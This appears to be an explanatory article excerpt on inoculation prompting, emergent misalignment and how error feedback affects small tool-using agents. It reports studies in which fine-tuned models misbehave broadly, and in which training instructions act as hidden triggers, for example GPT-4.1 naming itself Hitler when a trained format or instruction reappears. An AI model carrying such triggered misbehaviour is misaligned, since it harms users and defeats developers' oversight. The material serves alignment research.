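Adding the instruction during training subtracts an amount proportional to A from the reward for that response. Suppose the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when asked to. If every training answer is in Spanish, training without the instruction has to raise the log probability of Spanish by log(1/0.01), or 4.6. With the instruction, it only has to raise it by log(1/0.9), or 0.1. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those. A baseline in reinforcement learning works similarly.

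The instruction's effect depends on its meaning. Tan and colleagues found that "You are Bob" inoculated a smaller model against Spanish only after they had taught the model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. A similar attempt with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a spurious feature. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one, then tested it on data with the pattern reversed. Adding an instruction during training that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

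The method therefore requires developers to know the false lesson in advance. It can also be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Removing a false lesson also doesn't necessarily teach the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained with the method rarely corrected a user's false claim and gave the right answer.

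### New triggers in place of old ones

Researchers have tested inoculation most often on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. This spread resembles overbroad blame. In tests on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that a strong inoculation instruction reduced the rate of such behaviour from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Instructions that didn't describe the bad behaviour helped less.

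But part of the benefit may have little to do with explanation. Riché and Warncke (2026) point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed instruction present throughout training can become a condition for the behaviour. The model then misbehaves less when the instruction is missing, whatever the instruction meant.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format, and when a test question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When training included the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character",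 most copies of the model almost never gave that name in a test without such an instruction.

However, when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back in a substantial share of answers. The models had evidently linked the behaviour partly to the instruction's wording, much as other models linked refusals to harmless words. The problem varies with the instruction, since a different inoculation, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century, had far fewer accidental triggers.

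Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to be truthful and helpful about everything else. When they later repeated the instruction, the model behaved badly on unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if the false answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if they were its own. When they were its own, prompts with similar wording no longer triggered the behaviour. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B.

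### Feedback that backfires

Developers also explain failures to models that have finished training. When an agent's tool call fails, its software usually adds the call and the error message to the record that the model reads before its next step. The model should then be less likely to repeat the call.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in all six small models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. On tool-use tasks, Gumaan compared the probability that a model would write a particular wrong call before and after the record showed that call failing. Among four possible calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54% on average. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they wrote exactly that call in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate varied widely, from 0%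 in two models and 3% in a third to 27%, 41% and 43% in the others.

Two things change when a failed call enters the record. The model can now copy the text of the call, and it has information that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded":

copying = log P(call | call and neutral message) − log P(call | no attempt)

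meaning = log P(call | call and error message) − log P(call | call and neutral message)

Copying and meaning together account for the whole change. In the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, copying contributed 9.9 and meaning 4.0, for a total of 13.9. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message should have made the call less likely, but the call became slightly more likely, perhaps because the message mentioned the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tasks, on repairing programs, error messages did push models away from the faulty code, but the effect of copying was far stronger.

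More informative error messages did not clearly change the probability of a repeat. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from the explanation.

Gumaan then let the Qwen2.5 model work through 24 tasks by itself.

| How the software handled a failed call | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Tasks solved |
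|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Kept everything but blocked exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the attempt caused the most repetition because it put the model back in the situation where it had made the mistake, and the model chose its actions without randomness. Reducing repetition did not help this model solve more tasks, because it had other weaknesses, such as writing ordinary sentences where it should have made a tool call.

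The models in this study are tiny by current standards. Within each family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the larger models copied less, and the effect may disappear in models hundreds of times larger. The study also tests what a model does after reading about a failure, whereas the studies of reasons and inoculation changed the model through training. Still, for small models, the results are a practical reason to describe a mistake without quoting it.

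### When the reason is wrong

A false explanation could make a misattribution persist. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments gave the learner a false reason for a rare severe penalty and then tested what it blamed.

The closest evidence is that Lampinen and colleagues' agents and Li and colleagues' models learned different lessons from the same data depending on the explanation they were given. If only one explanation had been true in each case, the learners given a false one would have scored just as well in training, so the error would not have shown up in their scores.

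Mistaken explanations are probably less harmful when they are inconsistent than when the supervisor makes the same error every time, such as always blaming the red sign. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, agents given random explanations did no worse than agents given none.

The harm also depends on how much the learner trusts the explanation. Suppose the robot's owners wrongly blame the sign. If the robot assumes they are right 95% of the time, their explanation multiplies the odds that the sign was to blame by 19. Reversing that would take 58 safe encounters with a sign on a dry floor if the hazard rate is 5%, or 293 if it is 1%, and a robot that now avoids signs would have none. If the robot assumed its owners were right only 60% of the time, their explanation would multiply the odds by 1.5, and eight safe encounters would be enough at the 5% rate.

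That lower level of trust may often be appropriate. When Shen and colleagues asked language models to find the first mistake in failed runs, the models rarely identified the decisive step. Developers who used such diagnoses as explanations could be teaching the wrong lesson most of the time. Correcting a false belief later may not undo its effects, as Seligman found with the béarnaise sauce.

An agent that can safely test an explanation doesn't have to take it on trust. The robot's owners could put the sign in a dry corridor, away from the stairs, and let the robot drive past it. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to run tests like this, but they learned from explanations that were never wrong.
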